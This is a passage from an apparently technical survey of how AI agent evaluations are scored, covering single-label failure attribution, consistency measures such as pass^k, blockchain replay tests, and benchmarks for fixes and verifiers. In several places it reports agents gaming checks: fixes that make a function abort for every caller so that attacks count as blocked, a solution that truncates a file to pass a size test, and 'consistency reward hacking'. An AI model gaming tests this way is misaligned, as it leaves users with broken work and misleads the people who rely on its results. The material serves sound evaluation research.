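| Original prompt | 6% | 15% |
| With numbered steps | 21% | 40% |
| With numbered steps and annotators' rules | 24% | 35% |

GPT-4o scored well above chance on the same runs and the same single labels when the steps were numbered. Much of the near-random result therefore came from how the researchers had presented the logs.

Ma and colleagues also found evidence that uncertain labels affect the scores. They reviewed 29 of the hand-built runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own possible errors. In seven, the reviewers could find no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-4o found the labelled step in 44% of the runs with certain labels and 24% of the runs with uncertain ones. GPT-5 found it in 53% and 7%, respectively.

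Some of that difference may arise because runs with several failed attempts are harder to diagnose, whatever the label. But the drop for GPT-5 is large, as one would expect if a capable model often named a defensible step that the label omits. Single labels probably lower the scores of good models, though they don't explain why GPT-4o started out near chance.

MP-Bench's figure of 56.1% also needs care, because a step that only one expert flagged is not necessarily a valid alternative. The other two experts may have missed a real error, or the one who flagged it may have been wrong. Runs by hand-built teams average 33 steps, and each expert spent about 31 minutes per run, or roughly a minute per step. If each expert wrongly flagged one correct step in 20, three experts would produce four or five mistaken flags in a run where nearly every step was correct. Steps flagged by only one expert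 count least in the ranking, so these mistakes would affect the models' scores less than they affect the 56.1%.

The broad question probably increased the disagreement too. Chen and colleagues asked annotators for one step per run and reported moderate to substantial agreement before any discussion. The agreement measures differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but experts who choose only the most important error may well agree more than experts who list every error they see.

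Researchers still use single labels for this task even when their definitions allow more than one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that several steps in a failed run may each meet the test for a decisive error, but it defines the task as recovering one labelled agent and step.

MP-Bench's annotations would allow a more direct test of its central claim. A researcher could score one set of model answers twice on the same logs, first against the steps that a single expert flagged and then against the steps that any of the three experts flagged. To find out how much of the gain in precision was deserved, the researcher would also have to read the experts' written reasons for the steps that only one of them flagged and decide which of those steps were really errors.

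## How a single reference answer distorts consistency

Measuring consistency by running an agent several times on each case has the same problem as measuring precision. The problem can grow with the number of runs, because each run gives the agent another chance to propose a valid remedy that the reference omits.

### Three measures

"Consistency" can mean that an agent gives the same answer on every run, matches the reference on every run, or gives a valid answer on every run. Suppose the runs on a case are independent, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a run produces answer *i*. Over *k* runs:

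chance of the same answer every time = Σ *p*ᵢ^*k*, summed over all answers

chance of matching the reference every time = *p*ᵣ^*k*, where *r* is the listed answer

chance of a valid answer every time = (Σ *p*ᵢ)^*k*, summed over the valid answers only

The evaluator calculates each figure per case and averages over the cases. With *k* = 2, the first formula gives run-to-run agreement.

Researchers also measure agreement in other ways. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, uses the share of runs that give the most common answer. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure how often all runs produce the same full text and how often they all produce the same extracted answer.

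*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the second measure under the name pass^k. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. If *c* of an agent's *n* runs on a case succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from those *c*, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With three successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10.

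τ-bench tests customer-service agents. GPT-4o completed about 61% of its retail tasks on a single run, but only about 25% on all eight. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been much more dependable on some tasks than on others.

Pass^k suits τ-bench because the benchmark's designers wrote each task to have only one correct final database state. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that agents rarely completed. Even so, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because other researchers had found errors in the rest, including wrong reference answers. Pass^k is harder to apply to past incidents, because an evaluator can't rewrite an incident so that only one remedy works.

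### Four agents on BeautyChain

For BEC, Bobadilla and colleagues list the division check as the reference. The checked multiplication and a cap at the total supply are also valid, but a ban on duplicate recipients would not have stopped the theft. Four imaginary agents would score as follows.

| Agent's answer on each run | Two runs agree | Matches the reference on all five runs | Valid on all five runs |
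|---|---|---|---|
| Division check | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One of the three valid remedies, at random | 33% | 0.4% | 100% |
| Checked multiplication | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Ban on duplicate recipients | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The agent that chooses at random would have prevented the theft every time, but two of its runs agree with probability 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and all five runs match the reference with probability (1/3)^5 = 1/243.

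The agent that always proposes the checked multiplication gets the same agreement and pass^5 as the one that always proposes the useless ban, so an evaluator who reports only those two numbers can't tell the agents apart.

Consistency scores also depend on how an evaluator measures agreement. The agent that chooses at random gives the same answer in all five runs only 1.2% of the time, but on average its most common answer accounts for 56% of the five runs.

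Rabanser and colleagues use a formula that is based on success instead of on the answers themselves. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its outcome consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

The consistency score equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. It is meant to separate consistency from accuracy. But if success means matching a single reference answer, the random agent has a true success rate *p* of 1/3 and a consistency of 1/9, while the agent that repeats the useless ban scores 1.

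Rabanser and colleagues also compared results on τ-bench with and without the faulty airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably improve consistency. That makes sense, because an agent marked as failing on every run due to a wrong answer key still counts as perfectly consistent.

More runs widen the gap in pass^k between agents that vary their answers and agents that don't. Suppose two agents prevent every incident with valid remedies, but the reference lists only half of the remedies each one gives. The first agent always gives the same remedy for a given incident, so its pass^k stays at 50% however many times it runs. The second gives the listed remedy on half its runs for every incident, so its pass^k falls from 50% on one run to 3% on five and 0.4% on eight.

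### Repeating a wrong answer

Agents often repeat their mistakes. Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Each model took nearly the same steps every time but most often gave a wrong answer on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, depending on the model. These cases made up 61% of the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, but 25% of those of Llama 3.1 70B. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), an agent gave the same answer in at least 60% of its runs on 21 of 94 questions that it almost never got right.

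*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for 12 models carrying out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. When a model missed a goal or broke a safety rule, it failed on the same item in at least one of two other runs 56% to 88% of the time. The researchers point out that some of this repetition may reflect difficult items.

When a model improves, repeated errors can make up a larger share of the errors that remain. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested two agents on finding the causes of software failures in 90 cases, with three passes each. With the model Luna, the agents solved about a third of the cases on some passes but not others. With the stronger model Sol, that share fell to 7–8%, and most of the remaining errors came from cases the agents missed on all three passes. Running the agent again would not reveal those errors.

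Some apparent repeated errors are caused by the reference answer. On the hardest questions, Mehta found 52 cases in which a model behaved consistently but was marked wrong. An annotator judged about 30% of those answers to be correct but worded differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". These questions had short factual answers. The share could easily be higher for incidents, where a correct answer can differ from the reference in substance as well as wording.

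### Zero variance on MyAntFarm.ai

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) reported a system whose quality did not vary at all. The test platform, MyAntFarm.ai, used one invented incident, in which 45% of requests to a login service began failing after an upgrade from version 2.3.0 to 2.4.0. TinyLlama, a small language model, handled the incident 116 times with a single prompt asking for the cause, remedy and risks together, and another 116 times with three prompts asking for them in turn, including each answer in the next prompt.

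The reference answer was the nine words "rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 verify database connection pool". A program measured correctness by counting how many of those words appeared in each proposed action, converting the share to a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over the actions. The three-prompt system scored 0.417 and the single prompt scored 0.003, which gives the reported 140-fold improvement.

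The following table applies this rule to four actions. The first comes from Drammeh's sample output and the others are invented.

| Proposed action | Reference words included | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback auth-service to v2.3.0 using kubectl rollout undo | 4 of 9 | 0.50 |
| Rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 | 5 of 9 | 0.75 |
| Redeploy the previous stable release | 0 of 9 | 0 |
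| Rollback auth-service deployment to v2.3.0 and delete database connection pool | 8 of 9 | 1.00 |

The first three actions do the same thing. The last gets full marks even though deleting the connection pool could cut the service off from its database.

The 140-fold figure is also fragile because its denominator is close to zero. Nearly all the single-prompt runs scored 0 for correctness, and the average of 0.003 probably comes from about two that didn't. If twice as many had scored above 0, the improvement would have been 70-fold. The comparison may also have been uneven, because in the prompts that Drammeh prints, the version number v2.3.0 appears in the risk assessor's instructions but not in the single prompt, and answers that include it score higher.

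The zero variance means that all 116 runs of the three-prompt system got the same score, not that the answers were identical or right. This is surprising, because the model was set to choose its words partly at random, and three prompts in a row give it more opportunities to vary than one. Drammeh credits the division of labour between the prompts. The coarse scale could also have hidden some variation, and a fixed output template would have removed it. The outputs are public, so someone could check these explanations.

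The overall quality score doesn't support Drammeh's argument that zero variance makes it possible to guarantee quality to customers. The score gives 40% of its weight to whether an action is technically feasible, which every run passed, and 30% each to specificity and correctness. A list of exact commands for the wrong service could score 0.70 with a correctness of zero, above the three-prompt system's 0.692 and well above the 0.5 that counts as "actionable".

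The results suggest that, on this incident, splitting up the prompt produced more specific advice that was closer to the recorded fix. They provide very little evidence about safety, because nobody applied the advice to a running system and no engineer rated it, although Drammeh planned a study with engineers. The 116 runs also measure variation on only one incident, so they can't show how the system would handle another.

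### Repeated readings on MP-Bench

On MP-Bench, variation between runs can help a model because In and colleagues combine the runs into one ranking of steps. If the model identifies something new in one run, that can improve the ranking.

They found that runs of GPT-5.1 disagreed substantially with each other, and that different models disagreed considerably more. They argue that a model's disagreement with itself mirrors the disagreement among experts. However, two groups can disagree at the same rate about entirely different steps, so the rate alone is weak evidence for this.

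Their test of mixed models is more convincing. One reading from each of three models produced a better ranking than three readings from any one of those models. The best combinations scored 0.50 on hand-built teams and 0.82 on generated ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone scored 0.44 and 0.79.

In and colleagues also varied the number of runs and the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. The temperature scores below cover all the logs.

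| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 | Hand-built teams, 3 → 10 runs | Generated teams, 3 → 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.516 | 0.535 | 0.436 → 0.462 | 0.687 → 0.720 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.552 | 0.552 | 0.381 → 0.420 | 0.782 → 0.777 |
| o3-mini | not tested | not tested | 0.432 → 0.486 | 0.413 → 0.460 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.592 | 0.447 → 0.475 | 0.766 → 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.389 | 0.455 | 0.295 → 0.344 | 0.662 → 0.723 |
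| GPT-oss-120B | 0.543 | 0.545 | 0.422 → 0.478 | 0.712 → 0.727 |

They describe temperature 0 as consistently worse, but only Qwen3-8B shows a large difference, and GPT-5.1 scored the same at 0 and 1. The published results include two sets of scores for three runs at the default temperature of 1, which give a rough idea of the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.789 on the generated teams in one set and 0.766 in the other, so differences of about 0.02 or less are weak evidence of a real effect.

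The gain from 3 to 10 runs is more believable. On the hand-built teams, all six models improved, by 0.026 to 0.056. On the generated teams, five improved, though Claude's gain of 0.020 is within the noise, and GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers. Atil and colleagues configured five models to be deterministic and ran them ten times on eight tasks, and accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs. Rabanser and colleagues list likely reasons, including arithmetic rounding and changes in load on the provider's servers.

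### Voting and tuning

A developer who wants more consistent answers can run the agent several times and submit the most common answer. Suppose an agent gives answer X on 70% of runs and answer Y on the rest. If the developer takes the majority answer from five runs, the submission is X 84% of the time, and the chance that two submissions agree rises from 58% to 73%. The effect on the other measures depends on what X and Y are.

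| Answers | Matches the reference | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| X is listed, Y is valid but unlisted | 70% → 84% | 100% → 100% |
| X is valid but unlisted, Y is listed | 30% → 16% | 100% → 100% |
| X is wrong, Y is listed | 30% → 16% | 30% → 16% |

In the first row, both published scores improve, but the agent prevents no more incidents. In the last row, voting makes the agent more consistent but less useful.

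*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) explains this with an identity. When a system replaces some of an agent's answers, accuracy changes by the share of cases that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Replacing one valid remedy with another adds to neither share, but it can change whether the answer matches the reference. In one of Sethi's tests, an agreement score separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but acting on it produced the same outcomes as a single run and used 4.3 times as many model calls.

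Voting raised the accuracy of the agents that Mehta tested by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points. An early wrong step tended to commit an agent to a wrong answer, so its errors recurred. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), voting lowered every model's accuracy on questions about common misconceptions, because the misconception was the most frequent answer.

Answering only when several runs agree can raise accuracy while reducing the number of correct answers. When Mehta accepted only answers on which three runs agreed, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 74% to 87%. But it answered only 54% of the questions, so it got 47% of all questions right. For a checking agent, that would mean higher precision but fewer incidents prevented, unless someone else handled the cases it skipped.

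Tuning an agent towards the listed answer inflates consistency as well as precision. If developers tuned the agent that chooses at random on BEC to always propose the division check, its run-to-run agreement would rise from 33% to 100% and its pass^5 from 0.4% to 100%.

Rewarding an agent for agreeing with the majority of its own answers needs no reference, but can have a similar effect. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows a model's answers narrowing towards a single one during this kind of training, and *From the Inside Out* (2026) calls the problem "consistency reward hacking". The method can still work well when the majority is usually right. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), rewards from majority votes on mathematics problems moved a model in nearly the same direction as rewards from the correct answers. But each of those problems had a definite answer, so the result doesn't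 show what happens to a valid remedy that only a minority of the answers propose.

Standard scores may not show that an agent has lost some of its remedies. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that two models with the same chance of a correct answer get the same pass@k, even if one can produce only a single solution and the other can produce many. The loss matters when an organisation cannot apply the agent's one remaining remedy. For example, an agent that always proposes editing the contract is little help once the code is live.

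### When identical answers are useful

Sometimes people want identical answers even when different ones would also be correct. If an agent used the same remedy to patch every token contract that shared BEC's flaw, a reviewer could study the remedy once and then check that each contract used it correctly. Three different remedies would take more work to review and maintain.

Auditors may also need the agent to reach its answer in the same way each time. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), which tests financial agents, therefore measures agreement on the decision separately from agreement on the sequence of steps. If an agent escalates a case in all three runs but follows a different sequence of steps each time, decision agreement is 100% and step agreement is 33%.

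Rabanser and colleagues argue that the need for reliability grows with an agent's autonomy. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can cope with an assistant that proposes the checked multiplication on Monday and the division check on Tuesday. If the agent installs its own fixes, nobody notices when today's answer is worse than the one that passed the tests. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require a minimum level of consistency before moving an agent from trial to regular use, but warn that developers can game such measures.

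For a recurring problem, the organisation can get identical answers more simply by having someone approve one remedy, then saving and reusing it. This works whether or not the agent would propose that remedy again.

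## Testing whether a proposed remedy works

If an evaluator can re-run an incident, the agent's remedy doesn't have to resemble the reference answer. The evaluator can install the remedy, repeat the incident and see whether the harm still occurs. For BEC, both the division check and the checked multiplication would pass this test, even if nobody had thought of either beforehand.

### The replay test

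A replay test checks that a remedy stops the incident and leaves legitimate activity alone:

1. Restore the system to its state just before the incident.
2. Run the incident on the unmodified system. If the result differs from the record, set the case aside.
3. Install the remedy and run the incident again. It must fail.
4. Take a recorded piece of legitimate activity, restore the state before it, and run it on the unmodified system. If the result differs from the record, set that activity aside.
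5. Run the same activity with the remedy installed. The result must match the one from the unmodified system.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for the rest of the legitimate activity.

Blockchains suit this test because they keep a public record of every transaction, and the same transaction run from the same state always gives the same result. Bobadilla and colleagues built a replay tool, PonderReplay, to check the InvariantEval guards. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks. To replay a transaction from block *N*, the tool copies the blockchain as it stood after block *N* − 1 and puts the new version of the contract at the old address. It then runs any earlier transactions in block *N*, and then the transaction itself.

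The tool compares the original record (*O*), a replay with the unmodified contract recompiled (*R*), and a replay with the guard added (*H*).

- If *R* differs from *O*, the replay is inconclusive.
- If *R* matches *O* but *H* differs from *R*, the guard caused the change.
- If all three match, the guard preserved the transaction.

Without *R*, an evaluator could blame the guard for a difference caused by the replay itself. The comparison covers whether the transaction succeeded, which calls inside it succeeded, and what values it left in storage. Checking only whether the transaction succeeded would miss cases where a call inside it failed.

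### What the expert guards did to past activity

All 28 InvariantEval guards stopped their attacks, which follows from how the researchers built the benchmark. Replaying 108,637 earlier transactions was more informative. The guards preserved 106,815 (98.3%) and changed 1,526 (1.4%), and the other 296 replays were inconclusive.

Two contracts, BEC and a token called grok, account for 93% of the transactions behind the 98.3% figure. Without them, the figure is 80%. If the 22 contracts with any earlier calls are weighted equally, the average is 75%. An evaluator should therefore report the result for each case as well as the total.

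A changed transaction doesn't always count against the guard. Bobadilla and colleagues read through the changes and sorted them by cause.

| Why the guard changed the transaction | Transactions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The guard was too strict | 969 | 5 |
| The caller broke a rule that the contract had failed to enforce | 467 | 2 |
| The transaction was an earlier attack or a rescue | 90 | 3 |

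The rescue took place at Anyswap, a bridge between blockchains, where a friendly hacker used the attacker's method to move funds to safety before anyone else could steal them. The guard blocks the rescue along with the theft because the two are technically the same.

The clearest mistake was in the guard for Yearn yDAI, which would have blocked 88 of 93 past calls because its authors overlooked the scheduled bot. Replaying the fund's history once was enough to reveal the problem.

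The 296 inconclusive replays are a smaller problem. In 185 of them, the original transaction or a call inside it had run out of gas, while the replay allowed more gas. In the other 111, small differences in earlier transactions from the same block had added up. Adding the guard changed the replayed result in only five of the 296.

### Fixes that block everyone

Huang and colleagues use a similar two-part test to score fixes by AI agents on 94 of the 541 attacks in CyberChainBench. The contracts in the other attacks could not be changed after launch, or lacked published source code or suitable past transactions. They tell the agent which function is at fault, the type of flaw and which transactions carried out the attack. The agent's fix must make the attack fail or earn less than 1% of the original profit, and every sampled legitimate transaction must still work as before.

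| Model | Attack blocked | Attack blocked and legitimate use preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.3% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 93 of the 94 attacks, but only one of its fixes also kept legitimate use working. The easiest way to block an attack is to make the function abort whenever anyone calls it. Agents did this during development, before the researchers added the check on legitimate use. If the benchmark had scored only blocked attacks, Gemini would have ranked first of ten and GPT-5.5 sixth.

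The published results include two scores for GPT-5.2, 17.5% and 24.5%. The 24.5% would be higher than the 23.4% that Huang and colleagues report as the best score. The 17.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 94, so it may come from an incomplete run.

Their definition of legitimate use is also risky because it covers any past transaction that successfully called the same function, which could include an earlier attack. In InvariantEval, 10 of the 11 earlier calls to the APEMAGA token's vulnerable function were attacks. If one of them entered the sample as legitimate, a correct fix would fail the test. Somebody has to check the sampled transactions, as Bobadilla and colleagues did with the ones their guards changed.

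The agents could run the test as often as they liked for 30 minutes, and their best attempt counted. These rules make it easier to write a fix that passes the test without solving the problem. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) review 33 studies and argue that evaluators should separate tests the agent could see from tests held back until the end. In one of those studies, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fixes that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones. The share rose modestly, to 25.5%, after the model revised its work against the visible tests.

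CyberChainBench's results also suggest that fixing a flaw can be hard even after someone has found it. GPT-5.2 scored 90.2% on EVMbench's fixing tasks when given a hint, but at most 24.5% on CyberChainBench when given the function and the type of flaw. The comparison is only a rough one because the contracts, hints and time limits differ. But the gap is large enough that evaluators should test fixes separately instead of inferring from detection results how well a model fixes flaws.

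### Proving a flaw by exploiting it

An evaluator can also run a test when the agent's task is to find a flaw. Peng and colleagues, who re-evaluated EVMbench in March 2026, gave five agents a copy of the blockchain from one block before each of 22 real attacks. An agent succeeded if its own transactions made a profit within six hours. It could therefore succeed by using any exploitable flaw, including one that the reference omits. In the separate detection test, the judge model can't give credit for a real flaw missing from its list.

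No agent produced a successful exploit in any of the 110 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly named the flaw in 13 of its 20 graded cases, so a failed exploit is weak evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. The agents often understood part of the problem but couldn't assemble the sequence of loans, approvals and trades that an attack needs.

The zero also reflects the use of early 2026 models without hints. In CyberChainBench, GPT-5.5 was given the flawed function and the type of flaw, and captured on average 44% of the original attacker's profit over 200 attacks. The older attacks may have been in the models' training data, but this probably explains only a small part of such results, since Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45% on attacks before 2025 and 39% on later ones.

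Rankings remain unstable even when the test runs the agent's answer. On EVMbench's own data, Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth of 26 configurations at finding flaws and tenth of 15 at exploiting them. Peng and colleagues also found that changing the software that runs a model could change its detection score by up to five percentage points. Some of these differences are probably noise.

### Scoring guardrails by whether the incident recurs

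The same approach can test guardrails for AI agents. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that responds when an agent causes harm, for example by copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. A response rule tells the agent how to recognise such an incident and repair the damage. The agent then writes a guardrail rule in plain language, and the system checks later plans against it. The researchers count the guardrail as a success if it prevents the same incident in later runs, however the agent words it.

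They also compared response rules written by developers with ones written by GPT-5. The agent wrote the guardrails in both conditions, so this compares people and models only indirectly. The table gives the share of all incidents for which the system produced a working guardrail. The shares for GPT-5's rules are recalculated from the published rates, which use different denominators.

| Type of agent | Developers' response rules | GPT-5's response rules |
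|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 535 of 567 (94%) | 507 of 557 (91%) |
| Acts in a simulated home | 138 of 143 (97%) | 129 of 149 (87%) |
| Uses a web browser | 43 of 47 (91%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |

GPT-5's rules come close for code and fall further behind elsewhere, though the browser figures are each based on fewer than 50 incidents. Some of its rules were too narrow, such as one that covered a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object.

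The evidence on legitimate use is more limited. Xiao and colleagues ran 85 safe tasks, and the system flagged none as an incident. This test measures false alarms from the response rules, not how often the new guardrails would block a safe plan. One of their example guardrails blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into user folders, which could also stop an ordinary backup.

Language models also vary between runs, so an incident may fail to recur by luck. In the UK AISI tests, Mythos 5 took harmful actions in 9 of 43 runs. If a remedy did nothing, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* new runs would be

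(1 − 9/43)^*n*

This is 79% for one run and falls below 5% only at 13 runs. Replaying one smart-contract transaction needs no repetition, because the result doesn't vary.

### Tests that fit only one solution

A test that runs the agent's answer can still favour the experts' version. Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent edits the code to fix a described problem, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote alongside their own fix. If a test requires the exact error message from the developers' fix, for example, a working fix with a differently worded message will fail.

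Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used a language model to add stricter tests to the benchmark. The new tests might copy details of the reference fix, so they had the model look for and remove such details. They also wrote alternative fixes that should pass and loosened any test that rejected one. They then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that 53 still had added tests tied to the reference fix. They revised or removed those tests.

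They call the resulting 10.6% a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it is the share of tasks with a faulty added test, not the share of valid fixes that the tests rejected. The share of valid fixes rejected could be higher or lower, depending on how many agents chose a solution that the faulty tests excluded.

OpenAI audited the benchmark's original tests. According to Wu and colleagues, at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. The engineers found tests that required a particular implementation and tests for behaviour that the problem description never mentioned. OpenAI had selected tasks on which models gave inconsistent results over repeated runs, so the 138 were not a random sample. Tasks with faulty tests are probably more common in such a group, so their share of the 138 should not be applied to all 500.

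Comparing a fix's behaviour with the reference fix's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. In PatchDiff, another study that Wu and colleagues review, researchers generated inputs on which an agent's fix and the developers' fix behaved differently. They examined 77 such fixes by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often because nobody had specified what the program should do with those inputs.

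A more direct safeguard is to run the test on solutions already known to be right or wrong. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to write a program that accepts every correct solution to a task and rejects every wrong one. They then ran each program on a hidden set of such solutions. Across 222 tasks, these included 222 reference solutions, 1,344 valid variants, 2,629 ordinary errors and 798 deliberate attempts to cheat. A program that accepts only the reference solution would wrongly reject the valid variants.

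The 19 models' programs rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. Most of the wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything. In one banking task, the program rejected all nine correct solutions because its list of permitted actions left out a harmless query. The model had tried its program on a correct solution of its own that didn't use the query, but it never confirmed that any correct solution passed.

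Yin and colleagues score each model by adding the percentage of right solutions accepted to the percentage of wrong ones rejected, then subtracting 100. This score equals *c* − *f* from the earlier discussion of precision, the factor by which a matching rule shrinks the difference between two agents. GPT-6-astra scored highest in their main comparison, at 62. If an evaluator used its programs to score two agents whose true precision differed by 10 points, the scores would differ by about 6, assuming the agents' answers resembled the benchmark's.

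For BEC, an evaluator could run the replay test on the five valid remedies and on the failed ones listed beside them, such as the ban on duplicate recipients. If the test rejects a valid remedy or accepts a failed one, the evaluator needs to fix it before using it to score an agent.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

The developers' tests in SWE-bench Verified can also be too lenient. One task is to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. That program requires text, so the reference fix first converts the password to text. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 fixes that lacked the conversion still passed.

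After correcting their own faulty tests, Yu and colleagues rejected about 20% of the fixes that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved the agent from first place to fifth.

The true share of wrong fixes may be lower. When Yu and colleagues left out the 53 tasks with faulty added tests instead of repairing the tests, they rejected 1,683 fixes. Those tasks make up 11% of the benchmark but account for 23% of the rejections when they are included. The tasks may have had weaker original tests, or some of the repaired tests may still be too strict.

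*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined passing solutions one by one. An AI agent read the task and the solution, looked for a requirement the solution might break and wrote a test for it. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it, the agent-written solution failed it and a second AI agent agreed that the task required the tested behaviour. This last condition is meant to keep incidental details of the reference solution from becoming requirements.

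| Benchmark | Passing solutions | Broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 (43.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 (7.6%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 (29.2%) |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 (18.2%) |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 (53.6%) |
| Total | 4,487 | 1,545 (34.4%) |

In one DeepSWE task, the test compared the sizes of two compressed files. The model's solution cut the end off a valid file to make it smaller. This passed the test but left a file that nobody could open.

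The rate on SWE-bench Verified is well below Yu and colleagues' 20%. The solutions TESTJACK examined there came from one newer model, GPT-5.6, while Yu and colleagues' came from 30 agents submitted by the end of 2025. Better solutions or Yu and colleagues' stricter tests could explain the difference.

On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also tried a method that requires less work, reusing tests written for one solution on other solutions to the same task. The reused tests rejected 64% of the passing solutions, compared with 43% when the agent examined each solution individually. Only about half of the reused tests' rejections matched those from the individual examinations. The individual examinations may have missed real errors, but Yao and colleagues mainly blame unclear task descriptions. If they are right, many of the extra rejections may be unfair. A test that exposes a real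 error in one solution may therefore need review before an evaluator applies it to others.

### Attack variants that a replay misses

The three BEC remedies that are fitted to the recorded theft would pass a replay of it. To catch them, the evaluator can generate 19 variants of the attack, one for each number of recipients *n* from 2 to 20. Each variant uses the smallest value that makes the multiplication overflow, which is 2^256 / *n*, rounded up. The total then wraps round to a number below *n*, so the attacker needs fewer than 20 units of the token. Testing against these variants sorts the remedies as follows.

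| Remedy | Variants stopped, of 19 |
|---|---|
| Any of the five valid remedies | 19 |
| `require(amount > 0)` | 4 |
| `require(_value < 2**255)` | 1 |
| Block on the attacker's address, with attacks from another account | 0 |

These results come from arithmetic, but an evaluator could run the same attacks in a replay. An agent that could see the variants might fit a remedy to them. For example, requiring `amount` to be at least 20 would stop all 19 variants, but an attacker who owned 100 units could get past that check by choosing a slightly larger value. It is safer to keep some variants hidden and draw others at random from all the values that overflow.

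This works for BEC because the flaw has a simple mathematical description. For an attack that manipulates a market price, the evaluator has to imagine what else the attacker could have done and may miss the method a real attacker would choose.

### Rare legitimate use

Recorded activity also covers only what people did before the incident. Six of the 28 InvariantEval contracts had no earlier calls to the protected function, and another six had 12 or fewer. Some CyberChainBench fixes may have been tested against only one legitimate transaction, the minimum for inclusion.

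If a remedy preserves all *n* sampled calls, the true share of calls it disrupts could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at 95% confidence, provided the sample represents future use. For the 43,951 conclusive replays on BEC, this is 0.007%. For the three on Unicly, another InvariantEval contract, it is 63%. Even a long history may contain no example of an emergency withdrawal or a yearly settlement, so the evaluator should write tests for such uses by hand.

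A replay also can't show how people would have changed their behaviour in response to the guard. PonderReplay runs each past transaction against the blockchain as it really was, including the effects of earlier transactions that the guard would have blocked. The operator of the Yearn yDAI bot would probably have noticed the first refusal and asked for access, so a count of 88 blocked calls overstates the lasting disruption. Replaying transactions one at a time could also miss harm that builds up gradually.

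### Incidents that nobody can re-run

No replay is available for many incidents. Nearly all the attacks in CyberChainBench took place within a single transaction, and Huang and colleagues note that it doesn't represent slower attacks, such as taking over a project by manipulating its votes. Outside blockchains, an evaluator can rarely restore the earlier state. For example, only Google could rebuild its mail system as it was before the Gmail delay of April 2022.

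Google's engineers tried the recorded remedy, the rollback, on the real system. Nobody tried a staged release, so only a general argument supports it. A simulation could strengthen that argument, but it would depend on assumptions about how the fault spread and how quickly engineers would have reacted. In such cases, the evaluator has to rely on expert judgement to decide whether an unlisted remedy would have worked.

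## Reviewing unmatched answers and correcting the score

Without a replay, an evaluator can still avoid rejecting valid answers by listing alternatives in the reference beforehand or by asking experts to review any answers that don't match it.

### References that list alternatives

Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) injected failures into demonstration online shops and published them as two datasets in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*. The larger dataset, AIOps2025, has 400 references, each with a list of phrases for the type of fault. For an overloaded processor, the list includes "CPU saturation", "CPU overload" and "CPU usage spike". An agent gets full credit if any listed phrase appears in the first 20 words of its stated reason. Otherwise, the scorer uses similarity of meaning. The word limit discourages agents from listing every possible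 fault.

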